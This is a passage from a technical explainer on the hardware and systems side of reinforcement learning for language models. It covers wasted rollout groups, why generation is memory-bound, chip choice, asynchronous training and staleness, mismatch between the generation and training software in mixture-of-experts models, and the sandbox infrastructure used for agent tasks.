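| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The group has no effect on the weights, although generating it took as much compute as any other eight rollouts of the same length.

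The table also shows that a lone success or a lone failure counts for more than a result in an evenly split group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation. The bias may not matter much in practice. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared this division with two alternatives, one of which applies no scaling, and all three performed about equally well.

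#### How often a group is wasted

If the model passes a task with probability *p*, the chance that all eight rollouts agree is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. This is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, but 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. Very hard tasks waste just as many rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, all eight rollouts fail 85% of the time. With a group of 64, all fail only 27% of the time, but the group takes eight times as much generation. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a set of SemiAnalysis experiments on open models, reports that groups of 8 or 16 are usual and uses 64 for a hard task such as writing low-level GPU code.

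Tasks get easier as the model improves, so more rollouts are wasted as training goes on. In one of the SemiAnalysis runs, which trained the open model GLM-5 on coding tasks, all 16 rollouts passed on an average of 55% of problems. The model's average reward stayed flat. The chips that update the weights spent 74% of their time waiting, mostly because so few of the rollouts they received were useful.

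*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reduces the problem by discarding the uniform groups and generating more until the batch contains only mixed ones. Adding this step to an otherwise finished recipe raised a 32-billion-weight model's AIME score from 42 to 50. Generating the discarded rollouts still uses compute, though. Khatri and colleagues avoided generating most of them by retiring any question that the model had passed at least 90% of the time, and the model reached a higher final score.

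### Why generation leaves the arithmetic units idle

A model generates one token at a time because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Every new token needs a forward pass through the whole network, so the chip must read the weights from its memory again. It also reads the KV cache, which holds intermediate results (called keys and values) for all the earlier tokens. Without the cache, the chip would have to process the entire text again for each new token.

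Training on the same rollout requires far fewer reads of the weights per token. The whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights from memory. The same is true of prefill, the stage that processes the prompt.

The standard remedy for generation is to write many rollouts at once, so that they share each reading of the weights. The size of the batch needed follows from two of the chip's specifications. With 16-bit numbers, a weight occupies 2 bytes and takes part in 2 FLOP for each sequence. A batch of *B* sequences therefore gives the chip *B* FLOP of work for every byte of weights it reads. Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, so the chip can perform

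(9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ÷ (3.35 × 10¹² bytes/s) ≈ 295 FLOP per byte.

With fewer than about 300 sequences, the arithmetic units have to wait for the memory. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, gives 298 using slightly rounder numbers. Switching both weights and arithmetic from 16 to 8 bits does not change this threshold, because the chip reads half as many bytes but calculates twice as fast.

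#### Long contexts shrink the batch

Sequences in a batch share the weights, but each needs its own KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, in How To Scale Your Model, uses LLaMA 2-13B, an older Meta model with 13 billion weights, as an example. At 16-bit precision, its weights take up 26 gigabytes, and the cache for one sequence of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes. An H100 with 80 gigabytes could hold only eight such sequences alongside the weights.

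Later models have smaller caches. The next table assumes a version of the same model with a cache one-fifth the size, a reduction similar to the one Meta made in Llama 3. One H100 holds the weights and fills the rest of its memory with caches. The GPU then takes about 24 milliseconds to read the weights and caches once and generate one more token for each sequence.

| Tokens per sequence | Cache per sequence | Sequences that fit | Tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic |
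|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.17 GB | 321 | 13,400 | 35% |
| 8,192 | 1.3 GB | 40 | 1,700 | 4.4% |
| 32,768 | 5.4 GB | 10 | 420 | 1.1% |

These are upper limits because they are based on the chip's full memory bandwidth. They leave out the arithmetic of attention, which would raise the last column somewhat for long texts. The trend is still clear, and at R1-Zero's initial limit of 32,768 tokens, about 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity would be idle.

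More memory would only partly solve this. If the H100 had room for 300 sequences of 32,768 tokens, their caches would total 1.6 terabytes. Reading them would take almost half a second at every step, while multiplying by the weights would take 8 milliseconds. A full solution requires either more bandwidth as well as more capacity, or a model with a smaller cache.

Two features of reinforcement learning make generation less efficient. First, rollouts tend to grow during training. R1-Zero's answers lengthened steadily as it learned to check its own work, and in the GLM-5 run, tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51. Second, rollouts differ greatly in length. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, found tenfold differences between attempts at the same prompt. As the short rollouts finish, the chip is left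 with a small batch of long texts, which is the least efficient combination. Their scheduler moves long rollouts to other chips and replaces them with shorter ones, which raised total generation speed by up to 48%.

Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a technical blog post, explains that the amount of arithmetic depends on the active weights, but with a large batch the chips have to read all the weights. The required batch size is therefore multiplied by the ratio of total to active weights. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro that ratio is 33, so nearly 10,000 sequences would have to share one copy of the model, though each copy is spread over dozens of chips.

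Some software techniques speed up generation. In speculative decoding, for example, a method that uses less compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, this can double the speed at no extra cost.

### Arithmetic and chip time

The rule of thumb for pre-training also works for a rough account of RLVR. For a model with *N* active parameters, generating a token takes 2*N* FLOP because it needs only a forward pass, while training on a token takes 6*N* FLOP. Suppose the developer discards half of the rollouts, so the model generates two tokens for every token it trains on. Suppose also that generation runs at 5% utilisation and training at 30%. Dividing the FLOP by the utilisation gives a measure of chip time.

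| | FLOP per trained token | Share of FLOP | Assumed utilisation | FLOP ÷ utilisation | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 4*N* | 40% | 5% | 80*N* | 80% |
| Training | 6*N* | 60% | 30% | 20*N* | 20% |

Generation requires less arithmetic than training but takes four-fifths of the chip time. If separate groups of identical chips handled generation and training, the developer would need four chips for generation for every one used for training.

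All three assumptions are illustrative. For comparison, in the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%, and the article does not explain the difference. Both reinforcement learning ranges cover the whole process, including the weight updates. In the example above, the two parts together perform 10*N* FLOP in the time that chips at full speed would need for 100*N*, so overall utilisation is 10%. This is within the range in the main text and at the top of the range in the appendix.

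Generation's share of chip time depends heavily on its utilisation. If training stays at 30% utilisation and half the rollouts are still discarded, generation takes 95% of the chip time at 1% utilisation, 67% at 10% and 50% at 20%. The number of discarded rollouts matters less. If the developer used every rollout, generation at 5% utilisation would still take 67% of the chip time, while using only 25% of the FLOP.

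The account also leaves out some compute. The model has to read the tokens in prompts and tool results. DeepSeek's version of GRPO also compares the model with an earlier copy of itself to stop it drifting too far, which requires another forward pass, or 2*N* per trained token. Developers now often omit that comparison, as both *DAPO* and Khatri and colleagues did.

Generation also takes more compute than weight updates in measurements from real systems, though the shares vary. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model with 8 billion weights on software tasks using 32 chips. Generation took 54% of each step, weight updates took 23%, and setting up the task environments took 15%. Generation therefore made up 70% of the time spent on generation and updates combined. In a SemiAnalysis run with the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model, 192 chips generated rollouts and 64 trained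 on them. The training chips still spent 30% of their time waiting and reached only 10.5% utilisation, so the 30% utilisation in the example may be too high. The run discarded 60% of its rollouts because the system deliberately started more than it needed and dropped the slowest. Many of those were unfinished, so the share of tokens wasted may have been smaller.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute can depend on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. If a company spends equal chip time on pre-training at 30% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning accounts for half the chip-hours and roughly half the cost, but only a quarter of the FLOP.

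### Which chips suit which job

Since memory limits generation, a chip with modest arithmetic can be good value if it has plenty of bandwidth for its price. The table compares four chips available in China. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but slower links to other chips, and the H20 has far less arithmetic but more memory. The figures for the H20 come from Gao and colleagues, and those for the A910X and BI-V150 come from Li and colleagues. The fifth column repeats the calculation that gave 295 for the H100. The last two columns use each paper's own prices and are scaled so that the H800 equals 1.

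| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Bandwidth | Batch needed | Arithmetic per dollar | Bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 1 | 1 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 37 | 0.43 | 3.4 |
| A910X | 313 | 64 GB | 1.9 TB/s | 162 | 0.94 | 1.7 |
| BI-V150 | 96 | 32 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 120 | 0.88 | 2.2 |

An H20 costs about a third as much as an H800 and would be a poor choice for pre-training. It is better suited to generation because it offers more than three times as much memory bandwidth for the money, and a batch of 37 sequences is enough to use its full computing capacity. *StreamRL* (2025) tested this by moving generation for a 7-billion-parameter model from H800s to 32 H20s and leaving training on H800s. The system processed 23–31% more for the same hardware cost.

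The advantage of cheap, high-bandwidth chips depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics problems with long reasoning and few turns, the H20s took 49–79% as long as the H800s. On FrozenLake, a simple game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% as long as the H20s. The model has to read new input after each turn, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do so. The case for cheap, high-bandwidth chips may therefore weaken as more training moves to long agent tasks, unless a developer sends different tasks to different chips, as Gao and colleagues do.

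Older and cheaper chips can also stay useful for longer. Li and colleagues note that companies add new chips gradually and keep the old ones running, so a pool for generation often contains several types. In their tests, the BI-V150 was faster than the A910X on short texts, but its lead shrank as the texts got longer. They therefore assign large batches of short rollouts to cheap chips and long rollouts to high-bandwidth ones. Companies can also generate training data on chips they bought to serve customers. Patel and AJ reported in 2025 that at least one AI company was doing this on idle inference clusters, which it had sized for peak demand.

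### One job becomes three services

Chen and colleagues divide an RLVR system into three parts. The generator is the group of accelerators that produces rollouts. The environment runs the tasks and checks the results, mostly in isolated sandboxes on ordinary processors. The trainer is the group of accelerators that updates the weights.

The trainer has similar needs to pre-training, including a fast network and 16 bytes of memory per weight. The generator needs only 2 bytes per weight because it doesn't store gradients or optimiser data. For a model the size of V4-Pro, that is 3.2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 40 H100s, compared with 320 for the trainer. Caches need additional memory. The chips that share one copy of the model still need fast links to each other, but separate copies don't exchange data while generating text, so the generator can grow by adding more copies.

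A developer can also alternate between generation and training on the same accelerators, as many early systems did. Every chip then has to suit both jobs, and *OrchestrRL* (2026) identifies the mismatch between their hardware needs as a limit on utilisation and growth. With separate groups, the developer can choose the type and number of chips for each job. But if training has to wait for the latest rollouts and generation for the latest weights, one group will always be idle. Most large systems avoid this by letting the generator continue with slightly outdated weights.

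## How are generation and training kept in step?

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the generator completes every rollout in the batch, the trainer updates the weights, and the generator starts the next batch with the new weights. Each batch comes from a single recent version of the model, but most chips sit idle for much of the round while the longest rollout finishes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, generation and training run at the same time, so the trainer learns from rollouts that slightly older versions of the model generated. This has roughly doubled training speed in several tests, but learning slows down or fails if the rollouts get too old.

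### One slow rollout

Suppose the generator has room for 16 rollouts at a time and the trainer needs 16 for each update. Fifteen take one minute each and the last takes ten. The trainer, on its own chips, then needs 1.5 minutes to update the weights, so the round takes 11.5 minutes. In the ten minutes before training begins, the rollouts use 15 × 1 + 10 = 25 of the 160 available slot-minutes, so the slots are empty 84% of that time.

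Real batches can be worse. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, measured rollouts during synchronous training on mathematics problems. After 100 steps the longest had 30,720 tokens and the average was 3,536, so the share of generation time lost was

**(longest − mean) ÷ longest = (30,720 − 3,536) ÷ 30,720 = 88.5%**

The share of empty slots was 74% at step 20 and grew as the answers got longer. These figures somewhat overstate the lost speed, because a chip with fewer rollouts left has fewer caches to read and produces each token a little faster.

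Adding chips does not solve the problem, because the model writes the longest rollout one token at a time, so it takes about as long on a thousand chips as on a hundred. Spreading the other rollouts over more chips also saves little time. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured a 7-billion-weight model on one H100 and found that its output rose almost in proportion to the batch size, up to 128 rollouts. Below that size, halving a chip's batch nearly halves its output and hardly shortens the wait.

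### What to do with unfinished rollouts

The simplest remedy is to start more rollouts than the trainer needs and discard those still unfinished when enough are ready. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Tencent did this with an agent that works in a Linux terminal, starting 560 rollouts per batch and keeping the first 512 to finish. Oversampling wastes the work done on discarded rollouts and biases training against long attempts, which are often the useful ones. In Hu and colleagues' logs, rewards varied most in groups where 4 to 11 of 16 attempts passed, and answers in those groups were 26–34% longer than in groups where 15 or 16 passed.

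The system can instead save partial rollouts and continue them in a later round with the new weights. This keeps the long attempts, but their KV caches came from the old weights, so many systems delete the caches and process the whole text again. On agent tasks, the developer also has to preserve the sandbox. Chen and colleagues point out that the updated model then starts from half-finished file edits it might never have made itself. They suspect this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs.

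In one-step-off training, the generator produces the next batch while the trainer works on the previous one, so the rollouts are one update behind. In the example, this shortens the round only from 11.5 minutes to 10, because a batch still isn't complete until its slowest rollout finishes. The gain is largest when generation and training take about the same time.

PipelineRL, which Piché and colleagues developed at ServiceNow, generates rollouts continuously instead of in batches. When a rollout finishes, it joins the trainer's queue and a new one takes its slot. After each update, the generator pauses briefly, loads the new weights, and continues every unfinished rollout from its next token. The 16 slots in the example now finish 16 rollouts every 25 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.6 minutes on average, which nearly matches the trainer's pace and is about seven times as fast as the synchronous version.

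The ten-minute rollout now spans six or seven updates, so its first tokens come from a much older model than its last. PipelineRL also keeps the KV cache that the older weights produced. When Piché and colleagues recalculated the cache after each update, the text distribution was only slightly closer to that of the newest model. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on an openly released model, describes using the same method but discarding rollouts that span too many model versions. Chen and colleagues call PipelineRL the de facto standard in open-source systems.

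DORA, Meituan's system, lets each rollout finish with the weights it started with. Different groups of chips hold different versions of the model, and most new rollouts start on the newest version. As an old version's rollouts finish, a central scheduler moves the remaining ones onto fewer chips and loads newer weights onto the freed chips. It can copy the KV caches of the rollouts it moves because the chips they move between hold the same weights.

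Keeping generation and training in step requires a good scheduler. When Hu and colleagues switched off the scheduler in their system, DORA, while training a 560-billion-weight model, rollouts took 2.3 times as long as in a synchronous system. DORA also limits the number of model versions in use and retires the oldest only after all its rollouts have finished, so an exceptionally long rollout can still hold up training.

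### How old can a rollout be?

Policy staleness is the number of weight updates between the model that generated a rollout and the one the trainer is now updating. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model's rule for choosing actions, which here means the probabilities it gives each token. Staleness builds up while the model generates a rollout and while the rollout waits in the queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) tested different limits on staleness and found that allowing older rollouts slowed early learning.

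Synchronous systems also train on somewhat stale rollouts if they split a batch across several updates. R1-Zero's training used 16 updates per round, so the rollouts were 15 updates old by the last one.

The usual correction is to weight each token:

**importance weight = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it**

Suppose an old model chose answers A and B half the time each, and the current model would choose A 80% of the time and B 20%. Among 100 old answers, there are about 50 of each. Each A gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 and each B a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the weighted totals are about 80 and 20, the same split expected from the current model.

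The correction makes the estimate noisier, because some answers now count for much more than others. The effective sample size measures the loss:

**(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 100² ÷ 136 ≈ 74**

The 100 old answers are about as useful as 74 new ones. If the old model had produced A only 10% of the time and the current model produced it 99% of the time, they would be about as useful as 10. Weighting also can't recover a solution that the old model never produced.

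#### Where the correction fails

Long rollouts cause a further problem because the exact weight for a whole rollout is the product of its token weights. If every token is 1% more probable than before, a rollout of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and would dominate the batch. Most systems therefore weight tokens separately and cap the weights, at 5 in the PipelineRL experiments. The cap reduces the noise but leaves part of the error uncorrected. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that weighting tokens separately leaves another gap, because each weight adjusts for the probability of its token given the text before it, but not for the probability that the current model would have written that text.

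The advantage can also be out of date. An old model might take a good first step and then make a mistake that gives the whole rollout a low score, even though the current model would have finished the task. Reweighting the first step does not change that low score. *COPC* (2026) proposes correcting the advantage as well as reweighting the steps. Its gains persisted with rollouts 64 updates old, and training ran 1.7 times as fast as with synchronous PPO.

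According to *Stale but Stable* (2026), a single limit for all tokens is hard to set because a few tokens differ far more from the current model than the rest. A tight limit slows learning from the reliable majority, while a loose one gives unreliable tokens too much influence.

### What asynchrony gains and costs

Piché and colleagues express the trade-off as a product:

**learning speed = improvement per rollout × rollouts processed per hour**

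If asynchrony doubles the number of rollouts per hour, the model learns faster as long as it learns more than half as much from each rollout as before.

Several teams have measured the increase in speed. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of ROLL Flash, an asynchronous system from Alibaba. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework from NVIDIA, and *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. All the comparisons in the table are with synchronous training and cover the whole training process.

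| System | Test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| PipelineRL, Piché and colleagues | 7-billion-weight model, mathematics, 128 H100s | about 2× |
| ROLL Flash, Lu and colleagues | 8-billion-weight model, mathematics, 128 GPUs | 2.1–2.2× |
| ROLL Flash, Lu and colleagues | ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 2.72× |
| ROLL Flash, Lu and colleagues | Software engineering tasks | 1.81× |
| DORA, Hu and colleagues | 32-billion-weight model, mathematics, 128 H800s | 2.12× |
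| MOLT, Hu and colleagues | 1.5-billion-weight model, 16 GPUs | 2.40× |
| Relax, Zhang and colleagues | 4-billion-weight model | 1.76× |

The measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Piché and colleagues compared PipelineRL with a conventional system that made 32 updates per round, the most it could make without becoming unstable, and they partly estimated that system's speed. DORA was 2.12 times as fast as synchronous training but only 1.11 times as fast as a system that saved partial rollouts. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from no longer waiting for stragglers, which simpler methods can also achieve.

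DORA's larger speed-up figures are for rollouts alone. In the benchmark tests, rollouts ran up to 8.2 times as fast. In production, with 4,096 accelerators and the 560-billion-parameter model, they ran 3.6 times as fast as in Meituan's tuned synchronous system on mathematics and tool use, and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks. Rollouts usually take 50–80% of a training step, according to the DORA paper. If everything else took as long as before, running rollouts 6.2 times as fast would make the whole step 1.7 to 3 times as fast.

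A little staleness is enough to get most of the gain. Lu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the time per step:

**time ≤ time for the work if spread evenly over all chips + longest rollout ÷ (allowed lag + 1)**

If generation must always use the latest weights, each training step can include the full wait for the longest rollout. Letting generation lag one update behind halves that wait, and a lag of two cuts it to a third, so each further update of lag saves less. In a test with 24 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, a lag of one raised throughput by 28% and a lag of two by 64%, but allowing more brought no further gain. Longer texts required slightly more lag and larger batches less, but two updates were enough in almost all the configurations tested.

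#### Does the model learn as well?

The experiments show little loss of quality at such lags. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model with lag limits of two and eight updates, and its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was close to that of synchronous training. With MOLT, a 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 48.80% on five benchmarks after 6,000 asynchronous updates, compared with 48.91% for synchronous training. A 30-billion-weight agent trained with a lag of about eight updates improved from 46% to 66% over 1,464 updates, but there was no synchronous run for comparison.

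The evidence from DORA is harder to interpret. When rollouts could be up to three updates old, its reward followed that of synchronous training for 100 steps, while one-step-off training ended lower. Staleness alone can't explain that difference, since one-step-off rollouts are only one update old. The paper reports that fresh rollouts passed 58.9% of the time and those one update old 55.6%, but that the gap vanished when problems of equal difficulty were compared. However, it measured difficulty by the same pass rates, so similar results within each category were almost inevitable. A better argument is that the model's pass rate rose by only about 0.11 percentage points per update, so a model three updates old should be barely worse at the tasks.

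Most of these tests used mathematics problems and models with at most 32 billion weights. Updates also vary in size, so a lag of eight updates can mean a larger change to the model in one run than in another. The greater risk is sudden failure. When Piché and colleagues raised their conventional system from 32 updates per round to 64, training diverged.

### Matching the two speeds

Asynchrony removes the need to wait for each batch, but the generator still has to supply rollouts as fast as the trainer uses them. The trainer runs out of work if the generator is too slow, and rollouts age in the queue if it is too fast. Chen and colleagues measured both rates in runs on Nvidia H200s, with a maximum staleness of 16 updates.

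In the Qwen3 run, the 64 training chips could process 2.75 rollouts per second, but the 192 generating chips delivered only 1.95 usable ones. These rates imply that the trainer waited about 29% of the time, close to the measured 30%.

Moving chips from training to generation would not have helped much. If both rates scale with the number of chips, the best split of the 256 chips is about 49 for training and 207 for generation, which would deliver 2.1 rollouts per second, only 8% more. Discarding 60% of the rollouts started was a larger loss, because those rollouts took time on three-quarters of the chips.

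The GLM-5 run was further out of balance, with the trainer waiting 74% of the time. It used 128 chips for training and 128 for generation, and the trainer could process rollouts five times as fast as usable ones arrived. By the same calculation, 43 training chips and 213 generating chips would deliver about two-thirds more usable rollouts. The developer may not be able to make that change, because the trainer needs enough chips to hold the model.

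Better tasks might help more than moving chips between generation and training. If the 55% of groups in which every attempt passed had also been useful, and attempts had stayed the same length, the same generator would have supplied about 2.2 times as much training data. But harder tasks usually need longer attempts, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Same weights, different probabilities

Even a rollout generated with the latest weights can be slightly off-policy, because generation and training normally run on different software, such as vLLM or SGLang for generation and Megatron for training. Given the same weights and text, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the next token.

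Rounding causes the mismatch between the generation and training programs. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can change even within one program when the batch size changes. Developers also often generate with 8-bit numbers and train with 16-bit ones, as Chen and colleagues did. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces such differences token by token through a single sentence, with identical weights in both programs.

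The importance weight can account for this if it has two factors:

**(current trainer ÷ old trainer) × (old trainer ÷ generator)**

Each term is a probability assigned to the same token. The first factor measures how much the model has changed since it generated the rollout, and the second measures how much the programs' probabilities differ.

#### Why experts make it worse

In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can change which experts process a token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place in the router's selection, a tiny difference can swap one for the other, which noticeably changes the input to the rest of the calculation.

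Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model and ran the same text through the training software. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens were sent to a different expert in at least one layer. The token probabilities from generation and training diverged 2.4 times as much as in an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model without experts.

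*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that staleness makes the problem worse because weight updates also change which experts the router selects. The trainer may then adjust experts that weren't used to generate the rollout.

Ma and colleagues address this with routing replay, in which the generator records which experts it used for each token and the trainer sends the token through the same ones. The trainer still calculates how much each expert contributes, so the router can keep learning. In their measurements, replay halved the divergence and brought it close to that of the model without experts.

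Replay also prevented training from collapsing. With ordinary GRPO, all five set-ups failed after 60 to 120 steps, but none failed once replay was added. In one of the failing runs, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%. GSPO, a variant that applies the importance correction to whole answers, also kept training stable without replay in the one set-up where it was tested. It scored 66.8 on average, against 68.1 for GRPO with replay.

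The records are large. T1's model has 48 layers with 8 active experts each, so the record for one token takes 1,536 bytes at 4 bytes per expert choice. A rollout of 33,000 tokens needs about 48 megabytes, and a batch of 512 such rollouts needs about 25 gigabytes. *Miles v0.1* (2026), on another training system, likewise finds that using the records adds little overhead but moving them adds a lot.

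How much this slows training depends on the software. Ma and colleagues measured a 3.45% increase in time with the veRL framework. In their own set-up, Zhang and colleagues measured a 32% slowdown with veRL and a 1.9% slowdown with Relax.

Agents introduce another mismatch when their software stores the model's output as text. Turning the text back into tokens can split a word differently, so the trainer receives tokens that the model never generated. Yang and colleagues avoided this by passing the original tokens to the trainer. Together with routing replay, this cut the average difference in log-probability from 0.021 to 0.013, or from about 2.1% to 1.3% of a token's probability. Some difference should remain because T1 trains one update behind.

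The largest published test used GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. Hu and colleagues trained it in MOLT with routing replay on 256 training GPUs for 28 updates. The recorded log-probability gap stayed between 0.00029 and 0.0012, and a filter for rollouts with excessive disagreement removed none. This shows that the two programs can agree closely at that size, but not how much replay contributed, since there was no run without it. The test also doesn't show that training would stay stable for longer. The reward stayed flat, and the first of Ma and colleagues' runs to collapse did so after more than twice as many steps.

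## What do agent tasks need besides accelerators?

A model learning to write software or use a computer must have a computer to work on, so each training rollout runs in its own sandbox, usually a container or virtual machine on ordinary processors (CPUs). CPUs cost little compared with the accelerators, but the accelerators sit idle if sandboxes start late or fail. Training also requires a steady supply of good tasks, which more hardware does not provide.

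### One sandbox from creation to removal

A mathematics rollout may consist only of text, but a coding agent reads and edits files, installs packages and starts programs. Each command depends on what the earlier ones did. If 16 attempts at the same bug shared one folder, they would overwrite each other's edits, and the test results would reflect a mixture of attempts.

Amazon runs a sandbox service called Sandman for its own training. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe how it handles a software task:

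1. The training software picks a task, which consists of a bug report, a code repository at a particular version, a set of tests and an image. The image contains the operating system, tools and files that the sandbox starts with.
2. The cluster chooses a CPU node, reserves processor time and memory, assigns a network address, loads the image and starts the sandbox. Sandman checks that it responds.
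3. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. Edited files and running programs stay in place between commands.
4. When the agent stops, the software extracts its changes and applies them in a second sandbox, which starts from the same image. Leftovers from the attempt therefore can't affect the result.
5. The official tests run in the second sandbox and produce the reward.
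6. Sandman deletes both sandboxes.

Sandbox deletion can fail if the training software stops waiting for a slow start request. The cluster may still start the sandbox, which then takes up memory unused. In one stress test of an earlier version, 5,904 sandboxes remained until a general clean-up at the end.

### Sudden bursts and long waits

From 3 to 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. Demand was very uneven. One group of runs requested 1.8 sandboxes per second on average, but 132 in a single second when two runs started together. Once running, a sandbox spent 74–91% of its time waiting for the model's next command.

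DeepSeek's platform, DSec, is much larger. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, give these figures for one of its several units:

| | One DSec unit |
|---|---|
| CPU nodes | about 160 |
| CPU cores | 30,000 |
| Memory | about 250 TB |
| Sandboxes per day | about 3 million |
| Most sandboxes at once | about 380,000 |
| Peak creation rate | over 5,000 per second |

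Three million a day is an average of 35 per second, so the peak rate is more than 140 times the average. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes that it needs at about the same time. The median container lasts 17 minutes, but one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

Other large training runs create a similar load. Reflection, an American developer of open models, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on 10,500 GB300s. If each rollout needs one sandbox, that is about 3.6 million sandboxes a day, slightly more than one DSec unit handles.

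### Promising more than the machine has

Since most sandboxes are idle at any moment, a node can host sandboxes whose combined requests far exceed its processor time and memory, a practice called overcommitment. In DeepSeek's data, about 90% of sandboxes used on average no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they requested. The sample code in the DSec report requests four cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. If all 380,000 sandboxes requested that much, the total would be about 50 times the unit's cores and six times its memory.

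Memory is harder to share than processor time because a waiting sandbox must keep its programs and files ready. The problem is worst for microVMs, small virtual machines that each run their own operating-system kernel. They isolate the model's code better than containers, but the node and each microVM may keep separate copies of the same file in memory. When DeepSeek made them share one copy, peak memory use fell by 40%, though peak CPU use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Freeing memory that held files no program had used recently cut average memory use by 21% but hardly changed the peak. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one node.

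Overcommitment can also slow down tasks that need quick responses. In a test with a chess program, each step took 45% longer when other sandboxes used half of the node's CPU capacity. Giving the chess program priority helped very little, but also keeping the other work off its physical core reduced the slowdown to 17%.

Amazon chose not to overcommit. Its standard sandbox reserves 8 gigabytes of memory and two virtual CPUs, each of which is one of a core's two hardware threads. One node type with 96 virtual CPUs has enough CPU capacity for 46 of these sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. A sample of 198 sandboxes used, on average, 10.5% of their reserved CPU and 1.9% of their reserved memory.

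DeepSeek's cluster also interrupts training jobs to make better use of its accelerators, often before long rollouts have finished. DSec then pauses the sandboxes and frees most of their memory, but saves their state so the rollouts can resume. *InfiX-V1* (2026), from a smaller developer that created over 100,000 sandboxes, describes suspending slow rollouts in a similar way during weight updates.

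### Loading only the files a task uses

Every software project needs its own code and its own versions of other packages. In one week, DSec served 11,268 base images and about 156,000 workspaces, which hold the files for particular tasks. Together they took up more than 130 terabytes, far more than one node can store. The median container image served only three sandboxes in a job, so keeping a copy on the node rarely helps the next request.

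Most of the data in a sandbox image also goes unused. In DeepSeek's samples, images for different programming languages averaged 4 to 12 gigabytes, and programs read only 4–13% of that. With on-demand loading, a sandbox starts with little more than a list of its files and fetches their contents when a program opens them. Huang and colleagues tested on-demand loading with 8,192 containers on ten nodes.

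| How the image arrives | Time to finish all tasks | Written to disk per node |
|---|---|---|
| Full download before starting | over 60 minutes | over 1,600 GB |
| On-demand loading | about 35 minutes | about 700 GB |
| Already on the node | about 35 minutes | about 600 GB |

On-demand loading was therefore as fast as having every image on the node in advance. In another test by Huang and colleagues, the whole job took 79 minutes when every sandbox unpacked an archive of the task's code and tools, and 45 minutes when a shared read-only copy was attached instead.

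Amazon needed on-demand loading less because each of its runs used only 24 to 88 images. Its nodes keep copies of recent images, which cut the median creation time from 17.4 to 4.1 seconds in one set of measurements. Yan and colleagues decided against on-demand loading because it would have required extra software on every node.

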